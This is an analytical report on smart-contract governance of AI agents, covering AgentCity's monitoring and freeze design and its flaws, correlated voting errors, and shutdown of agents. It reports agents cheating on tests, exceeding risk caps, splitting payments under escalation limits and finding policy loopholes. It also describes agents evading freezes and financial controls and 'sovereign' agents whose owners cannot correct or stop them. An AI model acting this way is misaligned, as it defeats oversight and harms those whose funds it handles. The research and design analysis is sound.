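The first two tiers are agent-immutable, meaning that agents can't change them but people can. People could therefore repair a faulty rule, which the owners of the Parity wallets could not do. Ruan and Zhang call the smart contracts "the law itself", but the agents make little of that law. They decide how to divide a job, but can't change the procedure by which they decide or add new templates for their contracts.

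The system provides four "clerk" agents to run the procedure. They register participants, lead discussions, supply evidence and turn approved proposals into contracts, but they can't vote or hold stakes. In their security analysis, Ruan and Zhang mostly treat these clerks as trustworthy and leave a full study of compromised ones to later work.

### How agents would pass a rule

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal.
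2. A clerk publishes performance data, and the agents take a straw poll and hold up to three rounds of discussion.
3. Each voting agent ranks all the proposals. The vote counts only if 60% of agents take part, and every agent has one vote whatever its reputation.
4. A program checks the winner against four conditions: it stays within budget, agents with the necessary skills exist, it respects the separation between lawmaking and other functions, and its tasks depend on one another consistently.
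5. A clerk called the Codifier fills in an approved contract template.
6. Another program compares the contract's values with those in the proposal and rejects any mismatch.

The count uses Copeland's method, which compares proposals two at a time and picks the one that wins the most comparisons. Suppose nine agents rank three proposals:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
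|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

B wins because five of the nine agents prefer it to A and six prefer it to C, although A would win if only first choices counted. Comparing the options in pairs makes it harder for an organised minority to win just because everyone else is divided.

Full rankings can also expose collusion, because agents that submit identical long rankings stand out. A bloc could avoid detection by agreeing only on its first choice and shuffling the rest. Ruan and Zhang's main test uses a bloc with identical rankings, which they acknowledge is the easiest kind to detect.

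Each agent gets one vote, so a vote costs as much as registering an agent. The prototype charges a refundable deposit of about $2.50 per agent, so someone could match the votes of 200 honest agents with about $500 in deposits. Ruan and Zhang present the prototype's amounts as illustrations. For real use, they suggest a deposit of 10% of a job's value, or $10,000 per agent for a $100,000 job.

The 60% threshold could also cause a deadlock like Yam Finance's. If more than 40% of registered agents stopped responding, no proposal could pass, although humans could lower the threshold.

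### Freezes and the human panel

AgentCity has a monitoring program that can freeze an agent automatically. The program converts the agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with the agent's last 20 tasks. If the output differs from the usual pattern by more than two standard deviations, according to two separate models, the program freezes the agent until a human reviews the case. More than 40 tool calls or 120 messages on one task also triggers a freeze. Because the comparison uses the agent's own past, it could miss an agent that misbehaved from the start or changed gradually.

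A human Override Panel can freeze and unfreeze agents, amend the constitution and impose sanctions, such as taking an agent's deposit. Its quorum must be at least 2*f* + 1, where *f* is the number of corrupt members the system should tolerate. The default *f* is two, so the minimum is five, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven.

The quorum is a weaker safeguard than it appears. One rule bars any member from being the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same kind, which implies that one member can approve some decisions alone. If fewer than half the panel is available and free of conflicts of interest, a single senior member may use emergency powers, subject to a later audit. By comparison, Arbitrum's security council always needs signatures from nine of its twelve members.

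Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing five of seven members would cost at least $71,000 on a $100,000 job, because each would have about $14,000 on deposit. This estimate is too high, because taking a member's deposit requires the agreement of two-thirds of the other members, so five corrupt members could protect one another's deposits. A bribe would need to cover only the risk that some of the five backed out.

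Sanctions are supposed to reach the human behind each agent, but the published registration function checks only that the owner's address isn't blank. It doesn't require the owner's signature, so someone could register an agent in a stranger's name unless a clerk noticed.

### Whether breaking the constitution is "impossible"

Ruan and Zhang write that unconstitutional rules are "impossible, not merely punishable", because the system checks each one before it takes effect. This can be true of a limit that a program can compute exactly. If a job has a budget of $1,000, a correct check will reject a plan to spend $1,200, however persuasive the agents find it. But the claim holds only for what the checks test, and only if the checks have no faults.

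An appendix to the paper lists four kinds of flaw that would pass the automatic checks on a contract's code:

- a hidden instruction that runs only on a certain input
- a value within the permitted range that someone has chosen to benefit an attacker
- a loop that an attacker can prolong until the transaction fails
- a payment that comes before the record is updated, as in The DAO

Ruan and Zhang estimate that a human reviewer would catch only 30–50% of hidden instructions, which they consider unacceptable for critical infrastructure. Only high-risk jobs require human review. Templates should make such flaws rarer, because the Codifier would normally fill in values rather than write new code. However, a flaw in a template would affect every contract made from it.

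The paper's own pseudocode contains an example of the fourth flaw. Ruan and Zhang report that a reviewer found a reentrancy bug, that they corrected it, and that an audit of the remaining contracts found no others. Yet the function that returns an agent's deposit after a completed task still pays first. Simplified, it reads:

```
function releaseStake(agent, task)
    require task is completed
    amount = lockedStakes[agent][task]
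    send amount to agent             // may run the agent's code
    delete lockedStakes[agent][task]
```

An agent whose account is a contract could therefore repeat the attack on The DAO and take money that other agents had deposited.

The pseudocode also contains a possible liveness failure. After repeated freezes, the monitoring program triggers an emergency stop, which disables its freeze function. The published version has no line that ends the emergency, so if a human restarted the job, the program could not freeze an agent for the rest of it.

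The most serious gap is in the step that puts a new rule into force. The main text describes a check on the blockchain, but in the appendix the certificate that a rule has passed is signed with the Codifier's key. The function that deploys the contract confirms that the caller is the Codifier but doesn't check the certificate, the agents' vote or the two other clerks' signatures that the procedure requires. As written, anyone who stole that key could deploy a rule that nobody had approved.

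Pseudocode omits details, so finished contracts may close these gaps. But the gaps are in the code meant to make violations impossible, and they remained after at least one round of review.

### The planned experiment

Ruan and Zhang plan to compare four versions of a simulated economy in which agents share resources and produce goods together:

| Version | Rules |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Emergent | Instructions in prompts |
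| AgentCity-Structural | Contracts and voting, without economic incentives |
| AgentCity-Full | Contracts, voting, deposits and rewards, and a simulated human panel |

Each version would run ten times, making 40 runs, with 200 agents and 200 rounds per run. Cooperative agents would make up 60% of the population, self-interested agents 25% and hostile agents 15%. At round 100, the researchers would add 15 more hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc, remove 20 agents with high reputations, and declare one completed stage of the work a failure. A second experiment would vary the number of agents from 50 to 1,000.

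The April paper describes the experiments as in progress and reports no results. A pilot had used five agents and imitation contracts written in Python. No later version with results seems to have appeared.

Comparing the second and third versions would test whether agents obey contracts better than prompts. But the third version also lets agents vote on their rules, and Ruan and Zhang cite experiments in which people complied more with rules they had made themselves. Better compliance could come from the voting, the enforcement or both. Some of it would be automatic, since an agent can't break a rule if the contract blocks the attempt. A more useful measure would be whether agents found other ways to do the same harm.

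Ordinary software would enforce most of the rules between periodic checkpoints on the blockchain, so the experiment would reveal more about enforcement by code than about blockchains. With ten runs per version, it could reliably detect only very large differences. Because the human panel would be a program following fixed rules, the results couldn't show whether real people would understand an alert and respond in time.

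### NetX's larger scheme

Ruan calls it a "Logic Monopoly" when the same agents plan, carry out and evaluate their own work. Ruan's remedy resembles AgentCity's separation of powers but is much more elaborate. Immutable contracts would hold the rules for each job, and the agents would run inside protected areas of a processor meant to prevent outside tampering. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO" before the system released a result or took an irreversible step. Agents would make deposits and pay fines in a token called NETX.

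The scheme has more than sixty named institutions, and Ruan illustrates it with a worked example of cross-border payment settlement. The example is a design exercise, so it provides no evidence about how real agents would behave. If people could buy votes in the Judicial DAO, they could capture it the way a large holder swayed UMA's decision on the Ukraine market.

*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an underlying blockchain designed for the frequent calls that agents make to one another, because existing networks mainly serve people transferring and trading tokens. The foundation behind all three papers has a stake in the conclusion that agents need their own blockchain.

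### Enforced rules compared with prompted ones

No published experiment appears to compare contract-enforced rules with prompted ones, but there is good evidence that prompts alone are unreliable. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested a range of models and found that every one broke the rules under at least one realistic condition. Some models treated a rule in the prompt as absolute. Others weighed it against costs, deadlines and what the user wanted, and stating a penalty led them to treat the banned action as an option that carried a penalty.

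AgentCity's fines could have the same effect. A fine deters an agent that calculates in this way only if

```
deposit × chance of detection × share taken > gain from cheating
```

Ruan and Zhang assume an 80.5% chance of detection and a fine of 33% of the deposit. The prototype's smallest deposit, about 38 cents, therefore deters cheating only when the gain is below about ten cents. To deter an agent that could steal the full value of a $100,000 job, the deposit would have to be about $376,000. If the agents checking the work all made the same mistakes, detection would be less likely and the required deposit would rise to about $631,000. Few agents' owners could tie up that much money, so where a contract can block an action, blocking it is better than fining the agent afterwards.

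Agents also break agreements they made themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents playing customers often broke agreements with cooperative suppliers. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% for agents playing suppliers. Agents still broke agreements when the chance of being able to comply rose from 55% to 95%, so the terms weren't too hard to meet. A smart contract could stop a customer from withholding payment, but it would need an oracle to confirm delivery.

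More explicit instructions don't necessarily help. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested whether three models playing poker would follow a decision rule based on game theory more often if the prompt stated it. None of them reliably did. Only one model followed the rule most often with this prompt, at 59.9% of the time, and the differences between prompts were small enough to be due to chance.

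These findings support enforcing rules with code, but the code doesn't have to be on a blockchain. Ordinary software that sits between an agent and its tools can block a payment just as effectively, as long as everyone trusts whoever runs it.

Enforcement also requires someone to translate the rule into code correctly. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which several models translated the same legal contract into a smart contract. All but Claude Sonnet left out the power to pause the contract, a critical part of the original. Claude Sonnet's version correctly implemented only six of the contract's twelve possible sequences of events. Newer models would probably do better, but a missing pause function is easy to overlook because the contract works normally until someone needs to stop it.

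### Agents voting on old proposals

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi and colleagues (2025) tested agents' judgement by having them decide how to vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agents' decisions closely matched the real results.

Agreement with past votes is weak evidence that agents would govern well. If 90% of proposals had passed, an agent that always voted yes would match 90% of the results. A model's training data may also have included some of the outcomes. The real voters were sometimes wrong, too. An agent that matched Tornado Cash's voters in May 2023 would have approved the proposal that handed control to an attacker.

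Past proposals were also written for human voters, so they can't show how agents would respond to manipulation. Once agents controlled a treasury, an attacker could test many wordings of a proposal on a copy of the agents' model and submit the one that worked best.

If all the agents voting on a proposal use the same model, a 60% turnout may represent one opinion counted many times. Fortune (2026) reports on simulated societies in which agents voted on one another's proposals, with each society run by a different model or a mixture. Agents based on Claude cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, an approval rate of 98%. Agents based on Gemini or Grok agreed about 55–85% of the time, and the mixed society had the most disagreement and substantive debate.

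## What would go wrong in a fixed voting and escalation contract for agents?

There is no large deployment to study, so this section uses an invented example. Suppose seven agents share a treasury of 500 ether. Each agent has a key and one vote. Payments of up to 10 ether need only the agents' votes, and larger ones also need a signature from a human's key. Nobody can change the contract. The arithmetic applies to any contract of this kind. The outcome also depends on the habits of agents and reviewers, some of which researchers have recently measured.

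### An open list and a closed one

Version A's treasury easily meets the capture condition. Anyone may register an agent for 0.1 ether, and a payment passes if two-thirds of current members vote for it. An attacker can register 14 identities for 1.4 ether and hold 14 of the 21 votes, exactly two-thirds. Payments above 10 ether still require the human key, so the attacker votes through fifty payments of 10 ether each.

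The fee would have to rise to about 36 ether per identity before the attack lost money, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too. If the fees went into the treasury, no fee would be high enough, because the attacker would get them back when emptying the treasury.

The honest side can register new identities too. Adding one gives it eight of 22 votes and leaves the attacker with 14, just short of two-thirds, so neither side can pass anything. To regain control, the honest side would need 28 votes against the attacker's 14. That would take 21 new identities in total, costing 2.1 ether, and the attacker could respond by buying more.

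In Version B, a payment needs five votes from seven named agents, and no function adds or removes a member. An outsider would have to steal five keys to approve a payment. But once the owners have retired three of the agents and lost those agents' keys, only four voters remain. That meets the deadlock condition, so nothing can pass again and the money can't be moved.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
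| Who votes | Anyone who registers for 0.1 ether | Seven named agents |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of current members | Five |
| What an outsider needs for control | 14 identities, costing 1.4 ether | Five stolen keys |
| After three lost keys | The other four can register replacements | Frozen for good |

Fixing the flaw in either version introduces the flaw in the other. In Version A, if three of the seven agents lose their keys, the remaining four could reach a two-thirds majority by registering two replacements for 0.2 ether, which would give them six of nine votes. But the contract can't distinguish a replacement from an attacker's identity, and closing the list to keep attackers out produces Version B.

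Suppose the designer instead makes Version B drop any member that has not voted for 90 days and require two-thirds of those who remain. Lost keys no longer freeze the treasury, but an attacker who can keep four agents offline for 90 days leaves three members, and two stolen keys are then enough to pass a vote. Letting five members vote in a replacement is safer, but it works only if someone replaces each retired agent before a third key is lost.

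### Seven votes from one model

Both versions treat seven votes as seven separate judgements. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five of the seven approve the same bad payment is

```
21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2  +  7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9  +  0.1^7  =  0.00018
```

or about 0.018%, roughly one bad payment in 5,700. If all seven agents run the same model and always err together, the vote approves a bad payment whenever a single agent would, which is 10% of the time. The other six votes add nothing.

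Real agents fall between these two cases. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a program was correct. They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score, part of which all the agents share:

```
score = √r × shared part  +  √(1 − r) × the agent's own part
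```

The agent errs if its score falls below a cutoff. The correlation *r* is 0 if the agents have nothing in common and 1 if they always err together. When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Between openly available models from different families it was still about 0.6. With that value and an error rate of 10%, their model gives the following for the seven agents:

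| Agents | *r* | Chance that a bad payment passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.018% |
| From different model families | 0.6 | 3.5% |
| Identical | 1 | 10% |

So seven different models would do better than seven copies, but they would still approve about 200 times as many bad payments as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. Adding agents has limited value because, with *r* at 0.6 and the same five-sevenths threshold, even an unlimited number would approve 1.7% of bad payments.

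Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result by another route. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation *c* between the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

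```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)
```

For nine judges and a measured *c* of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes, and for the treasury's seven agents it would give 2.1. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may come from judges reading an ambiguous sentence the same way.

That explanation is less plausible for questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

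People also make shared mistakes, but apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Using better models may not reduce shared mistakes, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models had more errors in common.

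None of these studies had agents vote on payments, so the 3.5% is an illustration. The direction of the effect is well supported, though, and when Li and Hai allowed for correlation, the best voting threshold changed in 41% of cases. A designer who permanently sets the threshold at five of seven votes is choosing it for the models that hold those votes at the start.

### Payments just under the limit

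The escalation rule compares each payment separately with the 10-ether threshold, so an agent can avoid asking a human about a 60-ether expense by proposing six payments of 10 ether.

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, describe the same gap in a simulated stock market. A check on each order rejected one for 60 lots but accepted six for 10 lots at the same price. A cap on the trader's total closed the gap. In the simulated attacks of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), split payments always got through without a limit on the total and never with one. For the treasury, such a limit takes one line:

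```
require paidInLast7Days + amount <= 10 or approved by human key
```

An attacker who controlled the vote could then take only 10 ether a week without the human key, and would need 50 weeks to empty the treasury. The cap has to cover all recipients together, or the attacker could get around it by rotating among them. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detectors on simulated agent payments. The detectors flagged 53% of the sessions in which an agent split its payments, but none in which it rotated among recipients. Each kind had only about 30 sessions, so the 53% is rough.

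It is less certain that agents would split payments without an attacker's help, but there is evidence that some look for such loopholes. Anthropic reported an example in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. In a customer-service test, an airline's policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets but allowed passengers to move to a higher cabin, where changes were permitted. The model upgraded the passenger, changed the flight and sometimes downgraded the ticket again. It seemed to do this out of sympathy for people in trouble. When the researchers reworded the policy to rule out any path to a change, the model stopped. A contract can't enforce a rule that broad unless somebody has listed the paths it forbids.

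In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated system that refused any refund above $500. Agents were supposed to pass larger claims to a human. No refund above the limit went through. Stettler and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, but the result is unsurprising because ordinary code did the checking. However, this kind of limit can't make an agent pass a claim to a human.

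Agents can also exceed a limit when nobody has asked them to. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight models manage investments with a cap on risky holdings. All eight refused when a user asked them to exceed the cap. When they had a profit target and no such request, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%. A contract would have blocked those trades, but nobody has measured how often the models would then have tried smaller ones.

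Telling agents to work honestly helps somewhat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents difficult tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Explicit reminders to work honestly often lowered the rates but did not reliably prevent cheating, and one model cheated more after a reminder. In a similar test on machine-learning tasks, *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that an explicit rule reduced cheating only from 60% to 54% of runs.

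These tests deliberately tempted the agents to cheat, so they don't show how often an agent would cheat in ordinary work. There is also good evidence of restraint. When Nandi and colleagues gave two Claude models legitimate trading tasks, the only alarms came from the models accidentally trading with themselves, and one model refused in all 240 rounds to help search for ways around the rules. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three leading models each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks without going over budget. The best current agents would probably not split payments in an ordinary week. But each agent's owner chooses its model, and the contract cannot check that choice, so the limit has to work for the worst model that any of the seven agents might run.

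### A limit that moves with the price

The limit is a fixed number of ether, but suppliers mostly set their prices in dollars. The dollar values given earlier for The DAO, the Parity wallets, Beanstalk and Tornado Cash imply these values for the same limit:

| Date | 10 ether in dollars, roughly |
|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | $125 |
| November 2017 | $3,150 |
| April 2022 | $30,600 |
| December 2026 | $14,500 |

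A designer who set a spending limit of 10 ether in 2016 so that agents could buy small supplies would have let them spend $30,600 at a time six years later. A falling price causes the opposite problem. The agents could have paid a $20,000 computing bill alone in April 2022, when it came to 6.5 ether. In December 2026 the same bill comes to 13.8 ether and needs the human key.

Stating the limit in dollars means relying on an oracle for the price. If someone could make the oracle report a price of $29 per ether, all 500 ether would count as $14,500 and could leave in one payment. The treasury could hold a dollar-linked token instead, but the issuer might be able to freeze it, and the token could collapse, as TerraUSD did. Having a human reset the limit once a year would avoid both problems, but Version B has no function for that.

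### A lost human key

If the human key is lost, the agents can never again make a payment above 10 ether. To pay a supplier who is owed 30 ether, honest agents would have to split the sum into three payments, which the escalation rule was meant to prevent. If the designer had blocked such splitting by capping total payments at 10 ether a week, paying the supplier would take three weeks, and the agents could pay nobody else during that time.

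The designer could add a deadline, but has to decide what happens to a payment if the key holder doesn't answer. If the contract rejects unanswered payments after 14 days, a lost key still blocks every large payment. If it approves them, large payments go through without a human check whenever the key is lost or its holder is away for too long. An attacker would only have to keep the key holder from answering for two weeks. A multisig makes the loss of a single key harmless, though all its signers can still be too busy to answer.

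### More referrals than a person can read

If each of the seven agents refers 40 payments a day, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each payment needs more than nine hours a day. The weekly cap makes this many referrals more likely, because once the agents have spent 10 ether, every further payment goes to the human, however small. Srivastava and Paul found that the median payment in their data from real agents was $0.007, and that one human review cost about a dollar, 143 times as much.

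A reviewer can keep up with requests by reading them less carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But according to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's data, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

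Anthropic published these figures to explain why it had made automatic approval the default, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human review. Other studies also suggest that human review is weak. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions one at a time allowed 96 (40%) of the 238 actions that went beyond what the task required. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than trust.

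If the treasury's reviewer caught 13.6% of bad payments, the human check would lower the rate for seven identical agents from 10% to 8.6%. Reviewing a payment isn't the same as reviewing a computer command, so this calculation shows a possible risk and doesn't predict the result. A person who sees one payment of 100 ether a month may check it very carefully. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests people do read a request when it is rare and covers a whole job.

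The designer should therefore refer few decisions to the human, and choose them well. *Approve What, Exactly?* used an assumed model of fatigue and found that fewer requests help only if the important ones remain. An attacker can drive up the number of requests by proposing hundreds of harmless payments above the limit and hiding the bad one among them. Reviewers also need to see the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a conventional approval screen that shows neither those actions nor the policy. On such a screen, a reviewer could not tell that a payment was the last of six linked ones.

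### What differs from human token voters

The biggest difference from a DAO is that agents can be copied. In a DAO where each token carries a vote, splitting 100 tokens among 100 accounts adds no votes. If each agent has a vote instead, an owner can gain votes by creating more identities, and can run them all on the same model. Ruan and Zhang tie every agent in AgentCity to a human owner, but one owner may still run many agents, and a message that persuades one copy to approve a payment will probably persuade them all.

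Speed is also a bigger risk with agents than with human voters. Most DAO votes stay open for days because people need time to read. Without a compulsory wait in the contract, seven agents could propose, approve and make fifty payments within minutes. The agents don't need the wait, so its length should depend on how quickly a person can notice a problem and act.

Human voters may keep their keys for decades, but developers replace models within months. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and by November *Agent Money Benchmark* was testing Fable 5.2. If an owner retires the key along with the old model, Version B moves one step closer to freezing. If the new model takes over the old key, it can vote without anyone having tested it under these rules, and the member list does not show the change. Newer models may also be less trustworthy in some respects. Phan and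 colleagues found that some earlier models cheated less on the same tasks, even when they found an opportunity.

Replacing models can also increase shared error. Suppose the seven owners start with models from seven families and later all switch to whichever is best, a change that nothing on the chain would show. By the earlier calculation, the chance that a bad payment passes would then rise from 3.5% towards 10%, unless the better model makes fewer mistakes.

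Token holders often fail to vote, but agents can vote on everything, so an attacker can't rely on low turnout. Most of the other weaknesses remain. A contract still identifies voters only by their keys and counts a vote from a bribed or deceived agent like any other. Losing the same number of keys still freezes it, whether people or agents held them.

### The example with one way to amend it

Now suppose Version B can be amended in one way. Any two of three human trustees can change the member list, the limit or the human key, and the change takes effect after a seven-day timelock. The trustees can't make payments or replace the code. AgentCity reserves similar decisions for humans.

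| Fault | Version B | With the amendment path |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents' keys lost | Frozen for good | Payments resume a week after the trustees name replacements |
| Human key lost | No payment above 10 ether ever again | A new key after a week |
| Price of ether moves | The limit drifts | The trustees reset it |
| Seven identical models | 10% of bad payments pass | About 3.5%, if the trustees bring in seven different families |
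| Split payments | Fifty payments of 10 empty the treasury | The trustees can only lower the limit |
| Too many referrals | The reviewer falls behind | A higher limit means fewer referrals, but larger payments go unseen |
| Keys needed to take control | Five agents' keys | Two trustees' keys and a week's wait |

The path can repair faults caused by outdated entries, such as a dead key or an old limit, but it can't add a rule that the code lacks. If the designer forgot the weekly cap, the trustees can stop split payments only by setting the limit close to zero, which sends every payment to the reviewer. A designer who expects to need a cap should include one from the start, even if it is set too high to have any effect.

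It also makes theft easier, because a thief with two trustees' keys could name five new members and a new human key, wait a week and take all 500 ether in one payment. The third trustee could see this happening but couldn't stop it. Letting any one trustee cancel a pending change would stop the thief, but then a single stolen key could block every repair. Giving that power to the agents would be worse, because five of them could cancel their own replacement.

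Even so, the trustees are probably worth having. Models change every few months, so seven owners could easily retire three agents within a year or two, and Version B keeps working after that only if the owners keep every old key.

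## Who can stop the agents if the contract cannot be changed?

Without trustees, nobody can change Version B, but its seven owners can still switch off their agents. An owner can end the agent's process, cancel its account with the company that supplies the model, or stop paying for the server. The contract will still accept calls from anyone with the right key.

### Switching off the agents

A payment in Version B needs five of seven votes. Any three owners can therefore prevent new payments by shutting down their agents, even though the contract has no stop function. A company that owned all seven agents could do this alone.

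Payments that already have enough votes are harder to stop. If Version B pays out like the five-agent treasury described earlier, anyone can call `execute` after the deadline, and no function cancels a proposal. A recipient could therefore collect the money even after all the agents have gone offline.

The agents' keys also keep working after the shutdown. An owner can revoke an agent's password for a website because the website keeps a list of valid passwords. But a blockchain key has no issuer who could cancel it, and Version B has no function for removing a member. An attacker who copied the keys before the shutdown can keep voting with them.

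Owners can also freeze Version B permanently if three of them delete their agents' keys along with the agents. In an emergency, they should instead suspend the agents and store the keys offline.

Switching off an agent does not reverse payments it has already made. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip in cryptocurrency. A bank can often reverse a mistake like that, but on a blockchain the owner can usually only ask the recipient to return the money.

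### Who else can intervene

Several organisations outside the contract can also interfere with an agent or its money:

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The machine the agent runs on | A copy of the agent on another machine |
| Model provider | The agent's access to that provider's models | An agent that switches provider or runs a downloaded model |
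| Company that keeps the agent's key | New signatures | Votes already cast, or copies of the key |
| Issuer of a dollar-linked token | That token, at any address the issuer blocks | Ether and other issuers' tokens |
| Exchange | Conversion into ordinary money through that exchange | Payments made directly on the chain |
| Operator of a website or oracle | Access through the site, or data from the oracle | Direct calls to a contract that needs no outside data |
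| The people who run the chain | Anything on it, if enough of them agree | Little in principle, but they rarely agree to act |

The first three can stop an agent, while issuers and exchanges can freeze its money. Only the people who run the chain can change what a fixed contract does. Ethereum's users are unlikely to organise a hard fork over 500 ether, worth about $725,000 in December 2026. On Arbitrum, nine council members would be enough to make such a change, as the seizures of 2026 showed.

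Marino and Juels point out that an agent can avoid many of these controls. It can use exchanges that don't check their customers' identities, choose a token whose issuer is lax, or pass its money through a mixing service. An agent could do this because someone told it to or because it had learned that some routes get blocked.

A designer can make outside intervention easier by having the treasury hold a dollar-linked token instead of ether, because the token's issuer can freeze the balance. But the owners would then depend on a company that has no obligation to help them, and a freeze would also block legitimate payments.

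### Harm that continues after the agent stops

An agent with access to a blockchain can also deploy its own contracts. Marino and Juels argue that this creates new kinds of AI harm. In their hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. Even if the owner switches the agent off, the contract can keep taking money from new victims.

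They group the dangers under three names. "Autonomy" means that nobody may be able to halt the agent's transactions or remove its contracts. "Anonymity" means that investigators may be unable to link an address to a particular agent, or even tell whether a person or an agent controls it. "Automaticity" means that payments need no trust between the parties. A supplier who wouldn't trust an unknown agent might still work for one if a contract guaranteed the payment. A contract offering a reward for a cyberattack could pay out long after its author had gone offline.

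Marino and Juels want researchers to explore several remedies:

- tests, before release, of whether an agent misuses cryptocurrency or can learn to use it without being given the tools
- spending limits, and multisigs that need a signature from a human or a more trusted agent
- reversible transactions, and kill switches in the contracts that agents deploy
- monitoring of the chain for signs of agent activity
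- human approval of unusual payments, for example through a fingerprint or face check on a phone

A kill switch would help most with accidents. If a well-meaning agent deployed a contract with a bug, its owner could turn the contract off. A criminal directing an agent would leave the switch out, and so might an agent trying to avoid interference. Spending limits have a similar weakness, since they bind only the account that has them and an agent can create another for free. They are still worth having because they cap what the agent can move out of the original account.

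Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics may see these as familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by agents, and that better training may make agents safe enough. They reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale than people and may pursue goals nobody gave them. Their real examples support the danger of irreversible payments well, but the pyramid scheme remains a plausible prediction. Besides the mistaken tip, one agent sent an attacker about $100,000 after a malicious command, and another began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. None of the three agents deployed a harmful contract that kept running after the agent stopped.

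### Agents that keep their own keys

Some developers deliberately make agents hard for their owners to control. They run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and the agent generates its signing key there. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls such agents "sovereign" because nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract its key, inspect its state or sign in its place.

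Their main real example is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its language-model agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. Some have survived under market pressure and others have died out. Observers have also seen them exploit quirks of the platforms they use.

According to Hu and Fangting, people deploy such agents mainly to earn money. An agent can trade or sell analysis, pay for its own computing and send the surplus to its owner. Sealing the key, like making a contract's code unchangeable, appeals to customers and investors because it stops the deployer from stealing the money they entrust to the agent.

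The main objection is that the owner loses the power to correct the agent along with the power to rob it. It is also hard to assign responsibility when the model, the processor and the computing network come from different companies, none of which can see inside. An agent that runs out of money stops, but anyone can revive it, perhaps decades later, by sending it more. Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" if it keeps working after its owner has died, lost the keys or drifted away. They expect people to contain such agents by refusing them services, since nobody could shut them down directly.

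Sealing also creates a practical problem for the treasury. The owners could no longer suspend an agent and store its key safely, because they wouldn't have the key. If three of the seven machines failed, the money would be frozen. Copying each sealed key to several protected machines would prevent this, but then stopping an agent would require finding and switching off every machine that held its key.

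A designer could avoid much of this by programming the agent, before sealing it, to shut down on a signed command from its owner. The owner could then stop the agent but not take its money. Customers would lose little if the shutdown also returned their deposits.

### What the law requires

The EU's Data Act has a rule about stopping smart contracts, but it covers very few of them. Article 36, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII* reproduces, applies to smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. The vendor, or a professional who deploys the contract for others, must include functions that can stop or interrupt it. The vendor must also control access, make it possible to archive the code and records, and declare that the contract meets the requirements. The article doesn't apply to contracts a company develops purely for its own use.

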